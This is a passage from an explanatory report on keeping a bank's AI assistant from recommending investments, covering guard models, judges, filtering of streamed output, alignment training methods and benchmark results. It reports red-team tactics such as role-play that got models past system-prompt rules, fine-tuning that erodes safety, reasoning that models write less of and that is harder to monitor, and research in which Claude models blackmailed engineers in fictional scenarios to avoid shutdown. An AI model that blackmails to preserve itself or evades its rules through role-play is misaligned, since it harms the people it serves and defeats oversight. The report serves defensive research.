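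The same trained guard scored 99% on synthetic texts. A bank that tested its filter only on generated examples could similarly overestimate its accuracy. The debate does seem to help, however. In a separate comparison, leaving it out reduced accuracy on human-labelled examples from 85% to 58%. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a vendor in this market.

For the bank, the main burden would be updating the guard when the rule changed. If its lawyers decided to ban comparisons between funds, the bank would have to add a sentence to the policy for a policy-conditioned guard, but it would need new examples to retrain a guard trained for the old rule.

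### Judges that reason before deciding

A judge model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. For the implied recommendation, it might spell out the link between "people in your position" and the savings that the customer described. This step should matter most for borderline answers and is hardly necessary for the general information or the open recommendation.

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built the other guard of that name at the US bank Capital One. It can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those that it classifies as difficult. The researchers tested it on users' inputs, not on assistants' answers, using policies that they had kept out of training. These are the F1 scores on those policies, with the average time per input:

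| Guard | F1, % | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on difficult policies | 88.2 | 7.45 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on all policies | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 |
| DynaGuard, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning | 77.7 | 62.97 |
| Gemma 4 26B, no guard training | 88.8 | 3.91 |

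AdaGuard scored 1.6 points higher when it reasoned about everything, but took more than four times as long. Reasoning only where it seemed necessary kept the gain and cut that time by about a third. More reasoning did not help the other two guards, and gpt-oss-safeguard performed much worse at the highest setting.

The small average gain hides larger effects in both directions. At earlier stages of AdaGuard's training, reasoning raised F1 by seven to nine points on difficult policies and made little difference on easy ones. By the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was applied to and turned another 17% from right to wrong. So the bank should not assume that a verdict with a careful explanation is more likely to be correct. The explanation may help a human reviewer find the relevant sentence, but it may not reflect how the model reached the verdict.

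The last row weakens the case for a specialised guard. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a general model, was both more accurate and faster than AdaGuard with reasoning. Gemma needs more memory, which is Kazemi Rad and colleagues' main argument for the smaller guard. A bank that can run a model of that size should try it with its own rule before training anything.

AdaGuard's times are much longer than PolicyGuard's 22.5 milliseconds, but the two were tested on different hardware and did different tasks. PolicyGuard checked one policy and returned a single label, while AdaGuard checked several policies at once and returned a structured response for each.

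### Translating an answer into logic

Bedrock Guardrails also offers a check that combines a language model with formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a firm's rules, but the guarantee covers only part of the process.

The firm first turns its policy into logical rules and variables, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, models then translate each conversation into premises, such as "this employee has worked here for 24 months", and claims, such as "this employee is eligible for parental leave". Software tests the claims against the rules and can find them valid, invalid, or true only under further conditions. It can also report that the premises conflict, the translation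 is ambiguous, the text is too complex, or nothing in the text matches the policy's variables.

The translation can be wrong even though the logic is exact. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes one safeguard, a confidence threshold below which the check reports ambiguity instead of a verdict. A "valid" result covers only the claims that the models translated.

This method works best when an answer makes a statement about the firm's rules. AWS's examples use a parental leave policy and, in a post on its news blog, a mortgage policy. The bank could use it to verify "You can withdraw from this account without a charge". But the check might well find nothing to translate in "People in your position usually do well with Fund X", which isn't about a rule. When that happens, AWS suggests serving the answer without this check or relying on other parts of the guardrail,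 such as topic policies. The bank would need to choose the second option, because the first would send the implied recommendation straight to the customer.

### What to do after a hit

The simplest response to a violation is to block the answer and show a stock message. This produces a false refusal when the filter is wrong, and even after a correct block, the customer may rephrase the question and the filter may miss a violation in the new answer. The stock message is more useful to the customer if it contains general information that the bank's lawyers have approved.

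Redaction removes only the offending part. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock can mask only sensitive information, for example by replacing a name with a tag such as {NAME}. Investment advice is much harder to redact. Guardrails AI, a framework that runs checks called validators, has a "fix" action for those that can supply a corrected value. Its *validator on fail actions* gives the example of "damn you!", which becomes "you!". This removes the swear word but arguably not the insult. Similarly, deleting "You should put the €20,000 into" from the open recommendation leaves "Fund X", which still recommends the fund to a customer who has just asked what to do with the money.

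Regeneration asks the assistant for another answer. The new request can include the reason for the failure, as it does in Guardrails AI, according to the company's *Error and Remediation*. Regeneration often helps, but it also gives a bad answer more chances to get past the filter. Suppose a question always leads the assistant to recommend a fund, and the filter has 80% recall. With one attempt, the customer has a 20% chance of receiving the recommendation. With up to three attempts and independent errors, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The errors may not be independent, and feedback could make the outcome better or worse. An assistant told to remove "you should" might drop the recommendation, or it might imply it in a way the filter is more likely to miss.

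The bank therefore needs a strict limit on rewrite attempts and a safe response when they run out. AWS's documentation on automated reasoning recommends a limit of two to five rewrites but is inconsistent about the final step. In a table, that step is to block the answer and return a fallback message, but in a flow chart it is to return the best answer with a warning. Only blocking the answer is acceptable for a legal prohibition.

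Repairing the answer in code, as BiasMix-Finance does, avoids repeated attempts but can leave an answer that contradicts itself. The models in that experiment returned a short explanation with their portfolio weights, and the repair changed only the weights. An explanation of why a 100% allocation to one bond fund is good makes no sense beside a portfolio of nine funds, so the software should replace it too.

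Passing unclear cases to a person is sensible but quickly takes up a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, where only one flag in 26 was right, the filter flagged 2,078 answers. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 104 hours, and reviewers who so rarely find a real violation may start approving answers without reading them properly. The reviewer must also have permission to give any answer they approve. If a branch employee without permission to advise approves the recommendation, it is still a breach.

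For complicated applications, Guardrails AI recommends having the validator raise an exception, which the firm's own code then handles according to which check failed. The bank could then send unclear answers to a reviewer and replace explicit recommendations with approved text. Before any of this affects customers, the bank can test Bedrock's filters in detect mode, which only reports results.

The software also needs a rule for when the check gives no usable verdict. In Feng and colleagues' tests, their largest AdaGuard model returned 8 invalid outputs in 1,000, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned 103. With two of the interfaces to Bedrock's automated reasoning, the check never runs if the developer forgets to tag the text for checking. The request still succeeds without an error, and the only sign of the problem is a usage counter that reads zero. The bank should treat a missing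 verdict as a hit, because otherwise an outage would turn off its compliance control.

### Checking finished or streamed answers

Most chat assistants stream their answers, showing text as the model generates it. A filter can check each piece before or after the customer sees it, or wait for the complete answer.

The major frameworks have different defaults for whether customers see text before it is checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that Bedrock normally holds each piece of text until the check finishes. An alternative mode shows text immediately and blocks only what comes after a detected violation. NeMo Guardrails has the riskier default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, once a developer turns on streaming with output checks, the customer receives each chunk before the check runs, unless the developer changes the `stream_first`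 setting.

A chunk in NeMo Guardrails is 200 tokens (words or parts of words) by default. "You should put the €20,000 into Fund X" is far shorter, so the customer would read the whole recommendation before the filter stopped the stream, and stopping it would not undo the advice.

Checking each chunk before the customer sees it fixes this problem but can still miss violations that build up over a long answer. By default, NeMo Guardrails includes the last 50 tokens of one chunk when it checks the next, so the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If the answer mentions the customer's ten-year horizon at token 100 and says at token 300 that Fund X fits, neither check covers both statements. A longer overlap would help. A chunk longer than any answer the assistant gives would also help, but it would mean waiting for the finished answer.

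Wen and colleagues tested whether a guard can predict a violation from a partial record of an agent's actions. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0% accurate after the first action but 81.9% accurate after five, and the researchers suggest that harmless intermediate steps obscured the early signs. Such predictions could let the bank stop an agent before it does something irreversible. They are less useful for a chat answer, because the bank can wait for the rest of the text.

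Streaming also limits the corrections a filter can make. Of Guardrails AI's seven built-in actions, only logging the failure and raising an exception work with streamed text. Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in the mode that shows text immediately. The filter also cannot detect that a required disclosure is missing until the answer ends.

Streaming helps because customers dislike waiting. If the assistant generates 50 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes four seconds. A guard as fast as PolicyGuard would add almost no delay, but a judge that took another seven seconds would nearly triple the wait. Running several checks in parallel, which NeMo Guardrails supports, limits the delay to that of the slowest check.

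The bank could also run a fast guard on every answer and send only the doubtful ones to a slower judge. But the judge can't catch a violation that the guard has passed with high confidence, so the guard must be set to flag too much. Most of the bank's answers are short, so the bank should hold each one until all the checks finish, and stream only text that its staff have approved in advance.

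## Training a prohibition into the model

The model's developer does most of the training behind a trained-in constraint before a bank becomes a customer. The bank can add some training of its own, but it first needs to know what kind of constraint it has bought.

### Examples and preferences

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, is imitation. Staff write or select a good answer *y* to a question *x*, and software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this quantity:

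loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token of the approved answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Training on the €20,000 question paired with the general information makes the model more likely to give that answer, and to give similar answers to similar questions. But the loss has no term for answers the bank wants to avoid. "People in your position usually do well with Fund X" resembles the approved text in tone and vocabulary, so training may hardly reduce its probability.

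By 2022, developers were adding reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score *r*. The developer then trains the assistant to maximise

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/β). Suppose the model can give only the three answers about Fund X, and β is 0.25. The other numbers are invented too:

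| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Probability after | After, if the implied recommendation earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 50% | 1 | 78% | 98% |
| Open recommendation | 20% | 0 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Implied recommendation | 30% | 0.8 | 21% | 1% |

The model will keep making implied recommendations if raters score them nearly as high as general information. Ordinary raters may well do so, because implied recommendations sound friendly and useful, whereas compliance officers would score them zero. Even with compliance officers as raters, this kind of training never reduces a response's probability to zero, so it can't offer the guarantee that a numeric validator does.

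### Learning from a written policy

Comparisons by people are slow and expensive, and the raters may not know the rule. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model instead criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and a model also picks the better of two answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) split a policy into clauses and use them to give detailed feedback. For the bank, the clauses might be "names a particular investment" and "presents it as suitable for the customer".

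With these methods, the policy affects the score, but the model need not refer to it when it answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which the company used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to reason about the policy first. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

1. Software attaches the policy to a question, with an instruction to consult it.
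2. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, produces its reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, checks the answers and discards the unsafe ones.
4. The developer removes the policy from the question and trains the assistant to reproduce the reasoning and the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning then refines the result.

For the €20,000 question, the reasoning in step 2 might be: "The customer has mentioned an amount and a period. If I name a fund, it will look as if I took them into account. I can describe the choices instead." After step 4, the model should reason like this even without being given the rule. The drawback is that the model needs more training if the law changes.

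Some unsafe behaviour remains after this training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model. An auditor also can't assume that the written reasoning is complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

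### The most helpful answer within the policy

Until 2025, OpenAI's safety training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show why this was fragile. In their test, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded malicious.

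For the bank, this approach would fail even with honest customers, because the €20,000 question has both lawful and unlawful answers. A model that can only comply or refuse must either risk making a recommendation or withhold information that the bank is allowed to give.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a permitted level of detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

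*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the policy, each between 0 and 1. A clear or severe violation has *s* = 0 and therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

Applied to the bank, with invented scores, the formula gives:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
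| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General information | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Open recommendation | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied recommendation, scored as a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The general information scores much higher than the refusal, as the bank wants, but the implied recommendation scores highest. OpenAI's scheme gives partial credit for borderline, low-severity violations, which makes sense for harms that vary in degree. But under a licence condition, an implied recommendation is a breach, so anyone adapting this reward for the bank should set *s* to 0 for every breach and use intermediate scores only for cases the lawyers consider unclear.

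To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, though those two differ in many other ways. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered each prompt four times.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was ambiguous. Safety stayed about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Across all malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and the alternatives that the training rewards score higher.

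Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provide better evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This would help a bank less, because even a gently worded recommendation would break the prohibition. None of the tests covered financial, medical or legal advice, so they are better evidence for the choice of reward than for any prediction about Fund X.

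Researchers have since tried to get similar answers while keeping firm refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model refusing the same requests but steers its response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. Steering changes the model's internal numbers while it runs, so a firm would need access to them, which usually means using an open-weight model.

### What the bank can change

A bank chooses a frontier model rather than training one. It can write a system prompt and perhaps fine-tune the model on its own examples, either on its own computers if the weights are open or through a supplier's service.

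Models can differ widely in how often they break instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted violations by 13 models on business tasks that involve answering from retrieved documents. GPT-5 had 660, Claude 4 Sonnet 731 and GPT-4o 1,121. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, had 848, fewer than the older and larger GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences are a good reason for the bank to run its own test questions on several models before signing a contract.

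Whether the system prompt outranks the customer's messages depends on another part of the developer's training. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, defines how the ranking should work. It starts with the responses that the highest-ranking instructions permit, then narrows that set with each lower-ranking instruction that is compatible with those already applied. With the bank's rule in place, a customer who writes "Keep it short" and "Tell me which fund to buy" should get a short answer without a recommendation.

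*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ordinary instruction following from the ability to keep following a rule when a user objects. For example, a model may follow a bank's rule perfectly until a customer challenges it. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request.

### How well system prompts hold

The most relevant measurements come from Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, a test that the chip maker NVIDIA built around 300 invented company policies from 30 industries. In the legal examples, an assistant for the public must not give legal advice, while one that supports lawyers has more freedom. The researchers tested 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. These are the percentages of clear violations:

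| Model | No policy, one question | Policy in prompt, one question | Policy in prompt, harmless questions first | Policy in prompt, adversarial conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 84.4 |

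Writing the rule down cut GPT-4o's clear violations from 9.6% to 0.2% on questions that asked outright for prohibited behaviour. General safety training could not have replaced the written rule, because a standard content-moderation model judged nearly all of these questions safe.

The bank still has reason to be cautious about the low figures, because they count only answers that the judge model gave the worst of five ratings. The milder ratings include hedged and implicit breaches. Counting the second-worst rating as well raises GPT-4o's rate on single questions with the policy from 0.2% to 1.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 3.9% to 12.4%. Some implied recommendations would probably get that second-worst rating.

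The last column gives the share of prohibitions for which at least one attack succeeded, not the share of conversations. One model planned up to five attacks on each prohibition, with up to seven turns per attack. If the five attacks were independent and equally strong, GPT-4o's 25.1% would mean that about 6% of the attacks worked, compared with about 31% for Qwen3 8B. Role-play and requests for mock documents were among the most effective tactics against GPT-4o. A bank's customer might similarly ask for "the letter an adviser would write to me".

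These figures also depend on an imperfect judge. In a small sample of GPT-4o's answers to the attacks, the human annotators agreed well with each other (kappa 0.73) but only moderately with the judge (0.51).

Models follow constraints less accurately as a conversation gets longer, even without an attacker. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. When the user set one constraint at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user set three at the start, and by 63% when the user added constraints gradually. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, with declines of up to 12%, 25% and 40% in those three conditions.

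The user set the constraints in that test, and they concerned style and format, such as avoiding pronouns. A prohibition in the system prompt takes priority over user instructions and may last longer. But a bank's prompt tends to accumulate rules over the years, and the results give the bank a reason to keep it short.

Accuracy recovered whenever a new constraint replaced an old one, so recent instructions seem to have more influence and periodic reminders are worth trying. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) includes a suitable message, which restates the active constraint and tells the model to resume full compliance. The paper also gives an example close to the bank's problem, in which a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend any product above $50, and it recommended $349 headphones at turn 17. Numerical conditions accounted for 63% of failures on logical rules, so the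 bank should leave price and risk limits to a validator.

However, models may break a constraint they still remember. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas over five turns under a constraint, sometimes with prompts that pressured them. Under pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite broke the constraint in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1%. Yet the models could still recall the constraint almost perfectly when tested after each turn. Asking an assistant whether it remembers its rules therefore doesn't test whether it will follow them.

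### How fine-tuning can weaken a constraint

A bank may want to fine-tune a model on its own transcripts so that the assistant can answer questions about the bank's products and sound like its staff. This can damage the model's safety training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a few malicious examples were enough to compromise a model, and training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its safety behaviour. Researchers have seen the same effect when adapting models to biomedicine, finance and law.

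One reason is that the new training changes weights that the old behaviour relied on. Another is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose the model learned to open risky answers with "I can't recommend a particular fund", and that its developer did little to train what happens after a different opening. Then, ignoring recommendations that follow a cautious opening,

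*P*(recommendation) = *P*(sales opening) × *P*(recommendation | sales opening)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first factor is 2% and the second is 50%, so the model recommends a fund 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on friendly sales conversations might raise the first factor to 60%, which would raise the recommendation rate to 30% even if no transcript contained a recommendation. A constraint that depends on the opening would also do little to prevent an answer that gives good general information and ends with "People in your position usually do well with Fund X".

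The model may still represent the difference between prohibited and permitted requests after its behaviour has changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones even as refusals decline. If the same is true of requests for investment advice, a bank with access to those numbers could use them for an extra check.

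Repairing the damage afterwards is harder than avoiding it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. In one example, a judge gave a narrowly fine-tuned model's answer a misalignment score of 95, and further training on harmless material reduced the score only to 55. The training changed only a small set of extra weights, as in the adapters that Ryt Bank uses, so a small adapter can still have a large effect.

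A bank that fine-tunes should therefore remove any advice from its transcripts, add examples of the assistant following the prohibition, and run the same compliance questions before and after fine-tuning. If the bank only wants the assistant to supply product facts, it can avoid the risk altogether by retrieving them from a database when a customer asks.

### Does the constraint carry over to new cases?

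No training set can contain every way of implying that a fund is suitable, so the bank needs the constraint to generalise to situations unlike the training examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a failure in which some Claude models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. The average rate of misconduct across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

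The researchers then generated the training answers with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training, much as deliberative alignment removes the policy. In the new examples, the assistant behaved the same way but explained its reasons more fully. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

Training on a different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In it, users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The model trained on this set also behaved best in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered, since misconduct rose to 19% when they weren't given a final rewrite to fit the constitution.

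Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first trained on documents about different specifications.

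OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Training on documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference to scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The models and documents differed from Anthropic's, so both findings can be right, but a firm can't assume that the method will work on whichever model it licenses.

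*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training can generalise. In the study, AI agents designed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the bank would have to build its own for implied recommendations.

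In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement describes a research team's priorities and gives less detail than an experiment would, but it comes from the company that reported the best results. Those results show that training on carefully chosen data can generalise well, but not that developers can routinely achieve this.

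The bank's task may also be harder in one respect. A model can work out from almost any description of good character that blackmail is wrong, but not that "Fund X has the lowest charge" is acceptable after one question and doubtful after another, or that a different bank may lawfully say more. By analogy with Kutasov and colleagues' results, training examples that explain the legal reason for each answer seem likely to work better than bare examples, although nobody in these studies tested that on financial rules.

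A misleadingly good test score is the greater danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A bank could get a similarly misleading score by training its model not to recommend buying investments and then testing it on more cases of that kind. To judge whether the model has learned the rule, the bank should test it on kinds of violation left entirely out of training, such as advice to hold a fund or recommendations made by comparison.

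## Measuring whether a filter catches domain violations

A filter's own records don't show the violations it missed, so a bank can measure recall only on violations that people found by other means. Testers can find some by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. Gehrmann and colleagues used the records of four red-teaming exercises to test how well general-purpose guard models work in finance.

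### General guards on financial text

The testers, whose backgrounds ranged from security to finance, attacked systems that answer open-ended financial questions from news and company filings. Annotators then labelled 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs, and marked 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs as violations. To measure false alarms, experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that the systems should answer.

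The labels fell into 11 categories. The closest to the bank's rule is "Financial Services Impartiality", which covers investment advice and suggestions of brokers or trading partners. Others include market misconduct, confidential information, defamation and irrelevance.

The researchers ran four guards twice, first with the developers' own categories and then with financial ones added to the prompt. These are the percentages of violating outputs that each guard caught and of ordinary queries that it wrongly flagged:

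| Guard | Caught, own categories | Wrongly flagged | Caught, categories added | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 13 | 5.2 |
| AEGIS | 11 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 0.0 | 25 | 32.8 |

ShieldGemma caught 25% of the violations, but only 18% of the outputs it flagged were violations, compared with 10.5% if it had flagged outputs at random. These figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the permitted outputs.

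The figures probably understate how well the guards would detect investment advice, because 394 of the 772 violating outputs were labelled "Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking", a category that neither set of prompts described. The paper's example of this category is an explanation of a country's economy in the voice of a pirate. A guard that caught every other violation but none of these would have had a recall of 49%. Even so, ShieldGemma caught at most about half of the remaining 378 outputs.

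Gehrmann and colleagues give recall by category only for inputs. ShieldGemma caught none of the 930 inputs in the advice category at first, and 73% after the change. Recall on inputs would not help the bank much, because its customers are free to ask questions such as "Should I buy SPY today?", one of the paper's examples.

### Why adding categories helped so little

Adding categories to the list mostly didn't widen what the four guards detected, even though they all take the list as text in the prompt. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had fine-tuned each guard on its original list, so the guards had learned to recognise particular harms rather than apply whatever definition the prompt contained.

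There is some evidence that the original Llama Guard does not apply category definitions one by one. It already covered violence, weapons and crime, which the researchers group under "Social Media Headline Risk". When they added the financial categories to the prompt, its recall on that category fell from 23% to 1%, even though the category's definition was still there.

The guards also did badly on financial examples of harms they were designed to detect. Developers reported F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.94 for three of the guards on their own tests, but those guards scored 0.34 to 0.58 on headline risk. All eight combinations of guard and prompt failed to flag "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?"

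The new definitions may also have left out too much. The text added to AEGIS for the advice category forbids helping users with transactions, for example by suggesting counterparties, brokers or trading strategies, but it omits advice on whether to buy, sell or hold, which the full definition includes. A guard that followed this text exactly would have had little reason to flag "Keep your units in Fund X".

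ShieldGemma's false alarms may have a simpler cause. It gives a yes-or-no result for one category at a time, and the researchers added six categories. If each new category wrongly flagged 6.4% of ordinary queries, independently of the others, at least one would flag about 33% of them (1 − 0.936⁶). A bank that adds prohibitions to a filter one by one should expect false alarms to accumulate in the same way.

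### What training on domain data changes

The guards in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), from KakaoBank and the Korean university KAIST, trained a newer guard to catch harmful requests that use the professional vocabulary of finance, medicine and law. One example asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so hiding one misleads anyone who relies on the valuation. A guard that doesn't know the term could easily pass the request.

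To build the data, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless questions about them. An old Mistral model wrote most of the answers because it complied with harmful requests more readily than newer models, and another model wrote refusals. Three language models then labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The training set combined 19,907 of these items with 36,746 general ones.

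The test set has 2,275 questions, 1,188 of them with answers. Authors with banking experience checked the financial labels, which software had already supplied, as with FinGuard. They agreed closely with the models (kappa 0.89 for questions and 0.98 for answers). Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

The first two columns of scores are F1, and the last is recall when each guard may wrongly flag only 1% of permitted answers. All are in per cent:

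| Guard | Questions | Answers | Recall on answers at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 64.2 |
| ExpGuard without domain data | 85.3 | 92.0 | Not reported |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 64.2 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 82.9 | 87.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 48.1 |

Domain data clearly helped with questions, where leaving it out lowered the score by eight points. It made almost no difference on answers, where the score fell by 0.7 points. That drop is smaller than the variation between three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, which scored between 91.4 and 93.3.

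A guard scores each text and flags those above a threshold. Much of ExpGuard's 15.3-point lead over WildGuard on answers came from using a threshold that flags more text, which a bank could do with either guard. At their usual thresholds, ExpGuard missed 10.5% of the harmful answers and WildGuard missed 37.1%, but ExpGuard also flagged 6.8% of the permitted answers, compared with WildGuard's 1.1%. When Choi and colleagues set both guards to flag 1% of the permitted answers, they caught the same share of the harmful ones. At that setting, ExpGuard still led in finance, catching 83.3% against WildGuard's 73.6%, but it fell behind in medicine and law.

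Choi and colleagues don't explain why domain data matters so much less for answers. One possible reason is that many of the test answers either carry out a harmful request or decline it, and a guard can often tell these apart without understanding the terminology. If so, the result would not apply to the bank, whose assistant will rarely carry out an obviously harmful request but may include a recommendation in a polite and accurate answer.

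A detector from the Bank of New York shows a larger effect on a narrower task. In *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues (2026) listed the kinds of financial information a bank must protect, generated synthetic examples and trained a model on them. The detector reached a recall of 0.98, while commercial filters from OpenAI and Microsoft had high precision but missed far more. Those filters were built for general harms such as violence and hate, so the gap mainly confirms that a filter needs training or instructions for what it is supposed to detect.

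Neither project deals with permissions. ExpGuard has 13 fixed categories, one of which is "Unqualified Professional Advice", and returns "safe" or "unsafe". It would give the same verdict on a recommendation of Fund X whether or not the bank was authorised to make it. To filter according to what it is authorised to do, the bank needs a policy-conditioned guard and has to check that the guard's verdicts depend on the policy.

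### High scores without the rule

A filter is rule-blind if it fails to change its verdict when the governing rule is removed or replaced. Such a filter can still score well if violations usually sound bad. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested for rule blindness in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by changing the rule and keeping the case the same.

Their main dataset, OmniCompliance, pairs rules from 20 areas, such as data protection, money laundering and platform policies, with descriptions of cases. The researchers removed a field that gave the outcome away, for example by mentioning a fine. They needed a detector cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so they built one from the internal numbers, or activations, of a language model with one billion parameters. For each area, they averaged the activations *a* over compliant texts and over violating texts, and took the direction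 from one average to the other:

*d* = (mean *a* for compliant texts − mean *a* for violations) / length of that difference

The score of a new text is *a* · *d*, and a low score suggests a violation. The method does not require further training of the model.

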